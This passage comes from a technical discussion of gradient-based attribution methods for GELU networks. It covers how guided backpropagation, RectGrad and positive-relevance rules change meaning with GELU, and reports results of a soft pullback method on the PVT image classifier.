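Guided backpropagation has no obvious equivalent in a network that uses GELU. Captum's version changes only ReLU modules, so on such a network it would return the plain gradient.

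A positive-only rule for GELU is possible, but it would have to specify whether to clip the signal before or after it passes back through the unit. If a unit with z = −1 receives a signal of −1, clipping before the unit removes it. The ordinary gradient step turns the same signal into 0.08, which clipping after the unit would keep.

The other masked rules also change meaning. A GELU unit can have a slightly negative activation, which gives a positive importance score when multiplied by a negative signal. RectGrad with a threshold of zero would therefore keep some negative signals and no longer match guided backpropagation. Under the positive-relevance rule, a negative activation times a negative weight would count as a positive contribution, so the rule would pass relevance through some negative weights.

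The soft method avoids these problems because it does not select signals by sign. On PVT, the default setting used GELU's own gate, Φ(z), and the network's own attention weights. The PVT results therefore test whether treating gates, attention weights and normalization statistics as constants helps, not whether extra softening helps. The pullback did better than the gradient in 13 of 20 comparisons on PVT. Doubling the temperature of the GELU gates made all five main measures worse. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers, not on language models.
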